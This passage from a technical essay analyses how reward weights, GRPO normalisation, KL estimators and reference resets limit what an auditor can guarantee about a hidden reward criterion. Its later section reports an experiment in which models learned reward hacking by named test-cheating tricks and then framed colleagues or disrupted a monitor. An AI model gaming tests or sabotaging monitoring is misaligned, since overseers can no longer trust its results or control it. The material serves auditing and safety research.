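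Now suppose helpfulness also varies, and is 1 for half of the replies in each set and 0 for the other half. The standard deviation of the total rises to about 0.5, so the third criterion makes a difference of only 0.2 to the advantages, instead of 2. Hu and colleagues describe this effect through the variance of the total reward, which is the sum of all the components' variances and covariances. In their worked example, one large-scale component supplies 91% of that sum and so largely sets the divisor for the others. A component's influence for a given prompt therefore depends on how much the other scores vary among the sampled responses, and configuration files don't list that variation.

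Ties are common when a rule marks answers right or wrong. Bay and Yearick used measured success rates for 215,608 mathematics problems and calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be all right or all wrong. Even when the model solves a problem 90% of the time, 43% of groups tie. Some methods, such as DAPO, discard groups whose rewards all tie. But if the filter is applied to total reward, a tiny second component is enough to keep such a group in training. Judges that give finer scores produce fewer exact ties, but near-ties have almost the same effect.

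Training software usually adds a small constant $\varepsilon$ to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, but this does little to limit the influence of a component with a small weight. With $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the headphone replies would still have advantages of about ±0.83 at a weight of 0.001.

The division also enlarges random errors. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) notes that it turns very small differences between rewards into advantages of ordinary size, whether those differences are real or noise from the reward model. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the resulting noise in the updates, and this bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards for a prompt.

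### An adjustment of 0.05 and a single vote

In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) capped a small reward component and then worked out what the cap failed to limit. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 30 competition problems without using the correct answers. The model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and each solution received +1 if its answer agreed with the most common one and −1 otherwise. Solutions that agreed also received an adjustment based on how the model's uncertainty varied as it wrote. The software clipped this adjustment to between −0.5 and 0.5 and multiplied it by 0.1, so it could change the reward by at most 0.05.

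This cap does ensure that every solution in the majority scores at least 0.95 and every other solution −1. But when all eight answers agree, the main reward is the same for all of them. If $b_i$ is the clipped term, $\bar b$ its mean, $s_b$ its standard deviation and $\lambda$ its weight, the advantage is exactly

$$A_i = \frac{\lambda(b_i - \bar b)}{\lambda s_b + \varepsilon} = \frac{b_i - \bar b}{s_b + \varepsilon/\lambda}$$

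With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, the last term in the denominator is only 0.00001, so the weight nearly cancels and the advantages have a standard deviation of about 1. Without the adjustment, a unanimous group would have had no reward-based training signal.

In mixed groups the weight generally remains. If six solutions agree and two do not, the adjustment can separate two majority solutions by only about 0.11 in advantage. Gwak and Ritter therefore conclude that keeping the order of the rewards does not limit the size of a component's training signal.

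The accuracy results are less clear than this derivation. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 25.5% without the adjustment, 27.6% with it and 26.0% with random scores in its place. The confidence intervals for the gain over each alternative included zero, so the experiment does not establish how much the stronger signal changed the model's behaviour.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in models that recommend films, books and music. The training data are Reddit requests, each with replies from one or more people. A natural score for a recommended title is the share of these people who named it. If 40 people replied, a title named by one of them scores 0.025 and a title named by all of them scores 1. Suppose one list in a group of eight includes the title and the other seven score zero at that position. After division by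 the standard deviation, the list with the title has an advantage of 2.47 whether the title scored 0.025 or 1. The single person's vote has then counted 40 times as much as it should, and with $n$ people the amplification can be $n$-fold.

Rewards of 0 or 1 are much safer in this respect. Across all groups of eight that are not unanimous, the divisor then varies by a factor of at most 1.51. (This is little comfort to an auditor if the 0-or-1 component has a small weight, since the weight can still cancel.)

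In one of the team's runs with the averaged score, the policy's KL divergence from its reference rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. The same scoring worked with another model when the team also controlled list length, and it did as well as scoring each title 0 or 1. So the team describes the $n$-fold amplification as a worst case, not a typical outcome.

### Where GRPO's policy settles

Large advantages would matter less if the KL penalty soon stopped the policy from moving. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, calculate where it does stop. They look for a stationary policy, which is one that a further round of optimisation would leave unchanged. For very large groups, such a policy satisfies

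$$\Big(1 - \frac{r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]}{\beta\sigma}\Big)\, \pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $r$ is the total reward and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation among the policy's own responses. This is a fixed-point equation, because the average reward and $\sigma$ both depend on the policy that it defines.

Vojnovic and Yun interpret $\beta\sigma$ as the effective KL coefficient. If only one component varies, $\sigma$ is proportional to that component's weight, so reducing the weight weakens the penalty by the same factor. The penalty also weakens as the policy concentrates on one answer, because $\sigma$ shrinks.

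Suppose two answers differ only in a component with $w = 0.01$ and $R = 1$, and the reference policy gives the preferred answer 1% of the time. With $\beta = 0.04$, which Vojnovic and Yun cite as the default in a widely used Hugging Face training library, $s = 0.25$. In the closed-form optimum, the odds of the preferred answer grow by a factor of $e^{0.25}$, or 1.28, and its probability rises from 1% to 1.28%.

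Under GRPO, the difference in reward cancels from the fixed-point equation. If $p$ is the preferred answer's final probability and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ its reference probability, what remains is

$$\beta\,(p - p_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

Neither the weight $w$ nor the range $R$ appears. The solution is 99.8%. For groups of two, the result is 96%, because the better response in a pair gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, however close their rewards are.

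The probability has to be so high because no response that the policy gives can score $\beta$ or more standard deviations above the average. The fraction in the fixed-point equation is a response's advantage divided by $\beta$, and it must stay below 1 because probabilities cannot be negative. With $\beta = 0.04$, the preferred answer can score less than 0.04 standard deviations above the average only if it makes up almost all of the policy's responses.

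Reversing such a component has an even larger effect. If the declared criterion favours the other answer, the large-group formula gives this one a probability of about 0.16 in a million. The reversal raises that to 99.8%, a shift of 22 nats, although $2s$ is only 0.5.

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) derives a related result for GRPO without a penalty. For large groups and rewards of 0 or 1, training maximises $\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, where $p$ is the probability of scoring 1. This objective doesn't contain a weight either.

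Vojnovic and Yun's calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The policy can take any distribution for each prompt, limited only to responses that the reference policy could give.
- Training reaches a stationary policy, and GRPO's limit on the size of each update plays no role there.
- The explicit solutions are for exactly two possible answers, with groups of either two responses or infinitely many.
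- The figures of 96% and 99.8% also assume that each answer always receives the same reward.

If the other components add random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, $\sigma$ cannot fall much below 0.1, and the large-group equation gives 61% instead of 99.8%. This is still far above 1.28%. A real run could also fall short because it rarely samples the preferred answer. An answer with a probability of 1% appears in only about 8% of groups of eight.

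### GRPO's penalty also differs

The derivation in the first section used $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. GRPO estimates this divergence from sampled responses, but Vojnovic and Yun show that, at a stationary policy, the gradient of its penalty matches that of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, with the arguments swapped. The ratio of the new probability to the reference probability is then $1/(1 - A/\beta)$, where $A$ is the advantage, rather than an exponential.

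In the example with $w = 0.01$, the penalty contributes little to the extreme result. If GRPO kept its penalty but didn't divide by the standard deviation, the preferred answer would rise to 1.33%, compared with 1.28% in the closed form.

The penalty matters much more when $s$ is above 1 and the response is rare. Suppose that one of two responses has a reference probability of one in a million, and that a new component with $s = 2$ favours it as strongly as possible. The closed form allows 7.4 in a million. With the reversed penalty and no division, the stationary probability is 50%. The reversed divergence averages over the reference policy's responses, so it charges very little for making a response common if the reference policy almost never gives it. (A real run might never sample that response at all.)

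### Weights that did not set priorities

Liu and colleagues noticed a different drawback of dividing the total reward. Suppose a group has two responses and two components that each score 0 or 1. If the first response fails both, GRPO gives the second the same advantage whether it satisfies one component or both. Their alternative, GDPO, rescales every component separately before adding them:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\, \frac{r_{k,i} - \mathrm{mean}(r_{k,1}, \dots, r_{k,G})}{\mathrm{std}(r_{k,1}, \dots, r_{k,G})}$$

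It then subtracts the mean of these sums over the whole batch of prompts and divides by their standard deviation. In the example, satisfying both components now gives twice the advantage of satisfying one.

GDPO applies the weights after the first division, so a small component keeps a small weight even when all the other scores tie. But the range no longer matters, and a component whose scores differ by 0.001 within a group has the same influence as one whose scores differ by 1. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* shows that if there is only one component, the final division also cancels its weight. The result is the ordinary GRPO advantage times $\sqrt{B/M}$, where $B$ is the number of groups in the batch and $M$ is the number whose rewards vary. If only a quarter of the groups vary, their advantages double.

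Liu and colleagues tested whether weights set priorities in practice by training a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on 40,000 competition mathematics problems. One component rewarded correct answers and had a weight of 1. The other rewarded responses of at most 4,000 tokens, and the team varied its weight from 1 to 0.25. A lower weight should let more responses exceed the limit. The table gives the percentage of responses over the limit on AIME, a set of difficult competition problems. In the gated runs, the length reward was available only for correct answers.

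| Weight of length | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, gated | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.1% | 0.2% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 38.3% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.8% | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 51.2% | 32.8% |

Before training, 85.6% of responses exceeded the limit. Under ungated GRPO, halving the weight changed the share over the limit by only 0.2 points and raised accuracy from 50.2% to just 52.1%. That share clearly increased only when the weight fell to 0.25. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that keeping a response short is much easier than solving the problem, so the model learns to do it almost regardless of the weight.

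The weak KL penalty may be another reason. The runs used a coefficient of only 0.0005, so in the closed form the length component would have an $s$ of 2,000 at the highest weight and still 500 at the lowest. A fourfold cut in weight might therefore change little even without rescaling. The experiment cannot separate this effect from those of normalisation and difficulty.

Gating changed what the length component rewarded but left its listed weight at 1 and its scores at 0 or 1. With gating, the share of overlong responses under GRPO rose from 2.1% to 29.2%, while a fourfold reduction in the weight had raised it only to 4.9%. Two configurations with identical weights and ranges therefore produced very different models.

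### Which choices restore the bound

According to Vojnovic and Yun, GRPO returns to the closed form if training subtracts the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation and the penalty has the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Subtracting the group mean still multiplies the reward term by $1 - 1/G$, where $G$ is the group size. For groups of eight, this lowers the effective $s$ by an eighth, so $2s$ remains a valid limit.

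The next table applies these options to the same contrast between two answers, with $\beta = 0.04$ and a reference probability of 1%. The groups are very large in every row except the one for groups of two. The GDPO row uses Vojnovic and Yun's formula with $\beta/w$ in place of $\beta$, assuming that the final division over the batch is by 1.

| Division | Penalty | Preferred answer, $w = 0.01$ | Preferred answer, $w = 0.1$ |
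|---|---|---|---|
| None | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ | 1.28% | 11.0% |
| None | GRPO's | 1.33% | 60.7% |
| Per component (GDPO) | GRPO's | 7.6% | 86.5% |
| Total reward, groups of two | GRPO's | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| Total reward | GRPO's | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Total reward | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ | practically 100% | practically 100% |

Only the first row respects the bound. Changing the penalty while keeping the division by the group's standard deviation makes matters slightly worse.

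Dividing by a fixed number $c$ would be safe as long as the auditor knows it, because $s$ is then $wR/(c\beta)$. Dividing by the standard deviation of a whole batch is closer to this than dividing by the standard deviation of one group, since a single prompt has little effect on the divisor. The bound still doesn't hold exactly, because a substitution can change the spread of rewards across the batch, which rescales every other component. For example, two responses that differ by 0.2 in helpfulness are 16 nats apart if $\beta = 0.05$ and the divisor is 0.25. If replacing a third criterion raises the divisor to 0.26, the difference falls to 15.4 nats, even if the new criterion scores both responses exactly as the old one did.

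CorrGRPO solves the problem of ties in another way, by dividing by the square root of the sum of the correlations between components instead of the covariances. This divisor is 1 when only one component varies, so that component keeps its weight. But if two components vary and are perfectly opposed, their correlations cancel and the divisor is almost zero. A substitution could cause this by rewarding the opposite of another criterion.

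Some developers already leave out the division; Liu and colleagues cite Dr. GRPO and DeepSeek-V3.2 as examples. The results are mixed. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* reports that removing the division made responses better and more varied when a noisy reward model supplied the scores, but had little effect when rewards were sparse and noise-free. In Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiment, ordinary GRPO produced the correct format 76% of the time, while GRPO without the division never did. The format component was worth 1 point, which would give it an $s$ of 1,000 at the experiment's listed KL coefficient of 0.001. The exact optimum would almost certainly have used the correct format, but training did not find it.

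## Does training reach the policy that the bound describes?

The limit of $2s$ compares two exact optima, and a training run can end far from either. For instance, when trained without GRPO's division, the tool-calling model in the previous section never learned a format that the exact optimum would almost certainly have used. Some of the gap arises because training software has to estimate the penalty, and some because runs stop early or change their reference policy midway. Many developers also choose a $\beta$ so small that the bound would rule out very little even if training reached the exact optimum.

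### A listed penalty can have no effect

$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is a sum over all possible responses, which nobody can compute for a language model. Training software therefore estimates it from responses that the policy has just written. Let $\rho$ be the reference probability of a token divided by the policy's probability. The two common estimators add up one of these expressions over the tokens of a response:

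$$\mathrm{K1} = -\log \rho, \qquad \mathrm{K3} = \rho - 1 - \log \rho$$

Both average to exactly the KL divergence, because $\rho$ averages 1 over the policy's own tokens. K3 usually varies less from sample to sample.

Updating the model, though, requires the gradient of the penalty, which is how the penalty changes with the model's parameters. Changing the parameters affects the average penalty by changing both the responses the policy produces and the estimate for any given response. Subtracting the estimate from the reward accounts for only the first effect in the update, while adding it to the loss (the quantity that the software minimises by differentiation) accounts for only the second.

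For K1, the second effect averages out to zero. Suppose there are only two responses, with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$. A small increase in $p$ raises $\log p$ at the rate $1/p$ and lowers $\log(1-p)$ at the rate $1/(1-p)$. Weighting each rate by how often its response occurs gives

$$p \cdot \frac{1}{p} - (1-p)\cdot\frac{1}{1-p} = 0$$

K1 therefore gives the right gradient when it is in the reward and, on average, no gradient when it is in the loss. An auditor who reads $\beta = 0.05$ in the configuration of a run with K1 in the loss would calculate $s = 2$ for the impartial-advice component, but that run effectively has $\beta = 0$ and therefore no bound.

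Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared all four combinations:

| Estimator | Position | Average gradient of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | Zero | Unstable in many runs |
| K3 | Reward | Incorrect | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 | Loss | That of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\Vert\, \pi)$ for each token | Stable |

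They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems, with $\beta$ set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1. With K1 in the loss, the Llama model was unstable at every value except 0.1. The Qwen model stayed stable at 0.05 and did about as well as without a penalty, as expected if the penalty's gradient averages zero. They suggest that noise causes the instability, since a term that averages zero still varies from one update to the next.

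Putting K3 in the reward led to collapse at every $\beta$. According to the team's derivation, its average gradient is the correct one minus the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ for each token, so part of the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference. Putting K3 in the loss adds back exactly the subtracted term, so using it in both places gives the correct gradient.

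Of the two stable combinations, K1 in the reward performed better than K3 in the loss. At $\beta = 0.05$, the Qwen model's average score with K1 in the reward was 6.2% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19.1% higher on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama the gains were 15.9% on mathematics and 3.7% on the sciences. These are accuracy figures, so they do not measure how close either policy came to the closed-form optimum.

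Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, did measure this, on an artificial problem with only 100 possible responses. Updates with the correct gradient moved the policy towards $\pi^*$, and it came closer when each update used more samples. With K3 in the loss, the policy levelled off further away because it was converging to the optimum for GRPO's reversed penalty:

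$$\pi_{\mathrm{rev}}(y \mid x) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\lambda - r(x,y)}$$

Here $r$ is the total reward and $\lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the headphones, this formula gives the house brand 16.4% under the declared criteria and 69.4% after the substitution. The shift is 2.4 nats, close to the closed form's 2.6. The two formulas differ much more for rare responses, such as the one-in-a-million response that rose to 50% in the previous section.

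The results for language models also depend on how far the policy moves from the reference. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with $\beta = 0.001$, K3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar rewards at the same distance from the reference. They think this is because the policy had not moved far, and the two directions of the KL divergence are almost equal for policies that are close together. In another experiment, they used only the penalty to train an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one. The two models started far apart, and K3 in the loss made little progress.

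Tang and Munos also show that the strength of K3's penalty depends on an arbitrary choice in its formula. Multiplying the term $\rho - 1$ by any constant $c$ leaves the estimate of the KL divergence correct on average but multiplies the strength of the penalty in the loss by $c$. Two runs can therefore have the same $\beta$ and equally valid estimators but penalties of different strengths.

DeepSeek corrected its version of the penalty in *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) by multiplying K3 by the ratio of the current policy's probability for a token to that of the older policy that generated it. This ratio also depends on the parameters, so differentiating the product recovers the part of the gradient that differentiating K3 alone leaves out. Correcting the gradient for each token still doesn't fully give the gradient for the whole response, because, as Tang and Munos point out, a token also affects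 how far later tokens will diverge from the reference. Penalties computed token by token ignore this effect. When Tang and Munos included it in the imitation experiment, the divergence fell faster.

Clipping also changes the penalty. Some software limits the log-ratio of a response to between $-\tau$ and $\tau$, so that a few extreme samples cannot destabilise training. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) proves that this changes the objective by at most $\beta$ times the average amount removed, and that more data does not make the change disappear. The optimum can change a great deal. Suppose a response has a reference probability of 1% and its total reward is $4\beta$ higher than that of the only alternative. Without clipping, the closed-form optimum gives it a probability of 35.5%. With $\tau = 1$, the penalty per response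 stops growing once the log-ratio reaches 1, and the optimum of the clipped objective gives it 100%.

### How much does a near-optimal policy guarantee?

Even with the correct gradient, a training run normally ends before it reaches the optimum. The identity in the third section implies that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best objective value has a KL divergence of at most $\varepsilon/\beta$ from the optimum. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.05$, that is 0.2 nats, and Pinsker's inequality then limits the total variation distance to 32 percentage points. For the headphones, where the best value is 1.314, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 is a shortfall of less than 1%.

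A comparison of two trained policies has to allow for the shortfall in each training run. If the component's weight were only 0.01, so that $s = 0.2$, the exact optima could differ by at most 10 points, but the trained policies could differ by up to 73. Each run would have to come within 0.00001 of its best value to reduce the part due to training to 2 points.

The guarantee is weaker still for a single response. Suppose the exact optimum shows some behaviour once in a million responses. A policy with a KL divergence of 0.2 from that optimum could show it in 2.2% of responses, which is 22,000 times as often, whereas a substitution with $s = 2$ can make it at most 54.6 times as frequent. Another policy with the same divergence could never produce a set of responses that the optimum gives 18% of the time. The log-odds of that set would fall to minus infinity, while the objective would fall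 by 0.01.

The shortfall can also vary from prompt to prompt. An average divergence of 0.2 nats could come from 20 nats on one prompt in a hundred and none on the rest.

Zhang and colleagues use a stronger condition, that every response's log-probability under the trained policy is within $\hat\varepsilon$ of its value under the exact optimum. The log-ratio between two trained policies can then exceed the one between the two optima by at most $2\hat\varepsilon$, one $\hat\varepsilon$ for each policy. The allowance doubles for log-odds, because a behaviour can become more likely while its absence becomes less likely, so the limit on the log-odds shift is $2s + 4\hat\varepsilon$. With $s = 2$ and $\hat\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is 4.4 nats, and a 1% behaviour could reach 45%, compared with 35.5% if both policies were exactly optimal.

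The difficulty is in verifying the condition, since nobody can compute the exact optimum of a language model. A partial test follows from the closed form. At the optimum, the penalised reward

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

is the same for every response to a prompt. A developer can sample some responses and see how much it varies. If it varies a lot, the run has not converged.

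A small variation is less informative, because it can occur both at the optimum and where training has stalled. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) extends an earlier result to KL-regularised training and proves that the gradient almost vanishes when the penalised reward has low variance under the current policy. The gradient should vanish at the optimum, but the variance is also low when a better response exists that the policy hardly ever writes. If one response in a million has a penalised reward 1 point higher than all the others, the standard deviation is only 0.001. Training then barely changes the policy, and a sample of a few thousand responses will probably miss that response.

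Stopping early often makes a component's effect smaller than the closed form predicts, because the policy has had little time to move. An auditor should not rely on the effect staying small, because the developer can train for longer without changing any weight, range or KL coefficient.

### Resetting the reference policy

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference policy, so its effect depends on whether the reference stays fixed. When training a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. Each replacement resets the penalty to zero.

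Suppose each round reaches its exact optimum. The first round multiplies the reference probability of every response by $e^{r/\beta}$. The second starts from the result and multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$ again. After $K$ rounds,

$$\pi_K(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\Big(\frac{K\, r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

This is the optimum of a single round with a KL coefficient of $\beta/K$, so $s$ becomes $Ks$ and a substitution can shift log-odds by up to $2Ks$.

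With five rounds, the shopping assistant would recommend the house-brand headphones 0.15% of the time under the declared criteria and 99.8% of the time after the substitution. The shift is 13 nats, five times the original 2.6, although the listed weight and $\beta$ are still 0.1 and 0.05. If the substitution applied only in the last round, the shift would be 2.6 nats, because the contributions of separate rounds add.

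The same calculation covers a developer who trains in several stages, each with the previous stage's model as its reference. An auditor therefore has to know how many rounds there were and which criteria were active in each. Resetting the reference can be attractive because it lets the policy keep improving. Shah and colleagues note that regular resets can close the performance gap between runs with and without a penalty.

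### The KL coefficients that developers use

The running example's $\beta$ of 0.05 is large by recent standards, although *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to help with peer review, uses 0.1. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) uses 0.01. The DeepSeek run with the resets and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus both used 0.001. *Through the Valley* (2025), a study of small reasoning models, uses 0.0001, and *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools while they reason, uses 0.

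The next table shows what these values would mean for a component with weight 0.1 and range 1 if training reached the closed-form optimum in one round. Most of these recipes use GRPO, which rescales rewards and can make the component's influence even larger.

| Purpose of the model | $\beta$ | $s$ | Limit for a substitution, $2s$ | Highest new value of a 1% behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | 0.1 | 1 | 2 nats | 6.9% |
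| Safety | 0.01 | 10 | 20 nats | practically 100% |
| Reasoning (32 billion parameters) | 0.001 | 100 | 200 nats | practically 100% |
| Reasoning (small models) | 0.0001 | 1,000 | 2,000 nats | practically 100% |
| Tool use | 0 | none | none | 100% |

At $\beta = 0.001$ the bound is of no practical use for such a component. The developer would have to reduce its weight to 0.0005 to lower the limit for a substitution to 1 nat.

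These few recipes are not a survey, but developers have good reasons to prefer weak penalties. In experiments by Shah and colleagues, smaller values of $\beta$ gave higher accuracy, and a 4-billion-parameter model that learned to predict the inputs and outputs of programs did best with no penalty. They also cite researchers who omit the penalty to increase exploration and save memory, and note that Prime-RL, a popular training library, seems to have removed its KL term.

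The penalty still has uses. Large runs often generate responses with a slightly outdated copy of the policy, to save time. Shah and colleagues found that such runs could become unstable without a penalty, and that a $\beta$ of 0.005 stabilised them when K1 was in the reward or K3 in the loss. (None of the four combinations has a correct gradient in this case.)

A single model can also have several KL coefficients. DeepSeek found that the best strength for the KL penalty depends on the subject, and that mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none. A component of weight 0.1 might then have $s = 2$ for shopping questions and no limit for mathematics if the penalty is absent there, so a single value of $\beta$ for the whole run would not be enough for an audit.

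A KL formula in a paper is no evidence that the run had a penalty. *DeepTool* gives the K3 formula but sets its coefficient to 0. The recipe does clip updates, which discourages any single update from changing a token's probability too much. But clipping measures each change from a recent version of the policy, not from the original reference, and the run can last 1,000 steps. If every step raised a token's probability by 1%, that probability would grow about 21,000-fold over 1,000 steps, unless it reached 100% first.

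### Effects on other prompts

The closed form gives each prompt its own optimal distribution, which assumes that the model can change its answer to one prompt without affecting its answers to others. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make the same assumption for a different training objective and explain that it is exact only for a policy that can choose a separate distribution for every prompt. A real model produces all its answers with the same parameters, so each update has to suit many prompts at once.

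Training can make a component's effect smaller, because a change that earns more reward on questions about headphones may lose reward on questions about books, and the result is a compromise. The effect can also be larger than $2s$, particularly for prompts that were not part of training, because the software estimates the reward and the KL penalty only on training prompts. Suppose each update that moves the log-odds of recommending the house brand by 1 nat for headphones moves them by 3 nats for medicines. If all the training prompts are about headphones, the run can reach the exact optimum for them and stay within the limit of 4 nats. The shift for medicines could then be 12 nats, which is enough to raise the probability of recommending the house brand from 1% to 99.9%.

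Experiments on reward hacking show that training on one kind of task can change behaviour on very different ones. Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing what its designer intended. Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks during training also behaved badly elsewhere, a pattern called emergent misalignment. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce this result at the UK AI Security Institute with openly available models.

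They trained four models, ranging from 7 to 120 billion parameters, on competitive programming problems. One reward component, with a weight of 1, checked that the model had put its reasoning between the right tags. The other, with a weight of 4, gave 1 point if the format was correct and the program passed its tests. They deliberately left three ways to cheat. A program could make every comparison return "true", exit with a success code before the tests ran, or alter the test report.

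In one setting, the prompt described these tricks and told the model not to use them. In another, the team first trained the models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing the tricks, and the prompt did not mention them. The team also trained models in the same way with the tricks disabled. Comparing the two resembles a substitution, because the main component is called "tests passed", has a weight of 4 and scores 0 or 1 in both cases, but it also rewards cheating when the tricks are enabled.

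The team then gave the models tasks unrelated to programming contests, including one that tests whether a model will frame a colleague and one that tests whether it will disrupt a monitoring system. A separate model judged the answers and counted only clear cases of bad intent. These are some of the results for the Olmo models that had learned to cheat:

| Model and setting | $\beta$ | Framed a colleague | Disrupted the monitor |
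|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, tricks in the prompt | 0 | 18% | 1% |
| Olmo 7B, tricks in the prompt | 0.02 | 18% | 2% |
| Olmo 32B, tricks in the prompt | 0 | 27% | 7% |
| Olmo 7B, synthetic documents, first run | 0 | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, synthetic documents, second run | 0 | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, synthetic documents, first run | 0 | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, synthetic documents, second run | 0 | 15% | 15% |

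When the prompt described the tricks, most models did worse on these two tests than the models trained with the tricks disabled. With synthetic documents, the increase in overall misalignment was statistically significant for Olmo 32B. The increase was less clear for the run that reached 65%, because the comparison model had also become somewhat misaligned. The documents may account for part of the effect, since they made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning. On general questions about the model's values and wishes, the rates in the table's runs stayed below 8%.

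The experiment supports the concern about shared parameters. No reward component scored an answer about a colleague or a monitoring system, so the closed form would leave those answers as they were before reinforcement learning. But for at least some models, changing what the programming reward allowed also changed those answers.

However, it does not test the size of the bound. Most of the runs in the table had no KL penalty, and the team used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, so the closed form did not apply. The limits would have been very large anyway. In a further run with $\beta = 0.1$, Olmo 32B framed a colleague 16% of the time. With a weight of 4, $s$ is 40 and the limit is 80 nats, but even a rise from one in a million to 16% is a shift of only 12 nats.

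The results also don't establish that a stronger penalty prevents the spread. With no penalty and the same prompt style as in that further run, Olmo 32B framed a colleague 24% of the time and disrupted the monitor 27% of the time, compared with 16% and 10% at $\beta = 0.1$. But for Olmo 7B, a $\beta$ of 0.02 made almost no difference. The penalty also seemed to make that model's written reasoning less honest. The model cheated about as often, but more of its reasoning described a genuine attempt to solve the problem. There were too few runs to be sure of this.

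Other models show less spread, or none. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned to hack its reward, and a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of reward hacking. Both scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, although an internal feature associated with a toxic persona became more active in the GPT-4o version. How much a substitution affects other prompts therefore seems to depend on the model and its training data, neither of which appears in $s$.

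## What can an auditor guarantee from the weights alone?

The retailer's auditor can check numbers but cannot read the third criterion. Under the right conditions, those numbers support a promise that covers every criterion the label might hide:

> Suppose a component has weight $w$ and range $R$, the KL coefficient is $\beta$, and the eight conditions below hold. Then, whatever the component really rewards, the trained policy's odds of every behaviour on every prompt are within a factor of $e^{2wR/\beta}$ of the odds the declared criterion would have produced.

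For the impartial-advice component, the factor is 54.6, or 4 nats. The table's last column shows how much this limit rises when one condition fails.

| Condition | What happens if it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The run uses the weight that the auditor saw | Influence grows in proportion to the true weight | A true weight of 0.2 gives 8 nats |
| The training software clips every score to the stated range | A replacement can score outside the range | A replacement scored from −1 to 1 gives 6 nats |
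| The KL penalty works at strength $\beta$ | A misplaced estimator can cancel the penalty | No limit |
| The reference policy is the one an honest run would use | Training passes on any bias in the reference policy | Raising a response from 30% to 90% in the reference policy adds 3 nats |
| The other components stay the same | Each further replacement adds its own limit | Replacing accuracy as well gives 24 nats |
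| The total reward is a plain sum | A gate controls other rewards, and GRPO's division can cancel the weight | A gate on helpfulness gives 44 nats |
| Training has one round with a fixed reference policy | Each reset lets the policy move again | Five rounds give 20 nats |
| Training comes close to the exact optimum | Training errors add to the shift | Errors of 0.25 nats in every log-probability, in both policies, give 5 nats |

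A configuration file records the weight, $\beta$ and perhaps the number of rounds, but not the rest of this list. The auditor has to read the training code to learn whether the software clips the scores, where it applies the penalty and how it combines the components. The developer can allow this without revealing the criterion, because the rest of the code uses only the number that the criterion returns.

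The bound is the same for every reference policy, so the auditor does not need to study the one used. The auditor does need to know where it came from. Otherwise the retailer could use supervised fine-tuning to teach the model to prefer the retailer's brand, make the result the reference policy, and still pass an audit of the reinforcement learning.

The hardest condition to confirm, for the reasons given in the previous section, is that the policy is close to the optimum. Nothing in training enforces this for prompts outside the training set, so the proposition is more reliable as a statement about what the training objective favours than about the finished model.

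### The largest acceptable weight

Suppose the auditor wants to ensure that no behaviour's odds can grow more than $F$-fold. This requires $e^{2wR/\beta} \le F$, and taking logarithms gives a limit on the weight:

$$w \le \frac{\beta \ln F}{2R}$$

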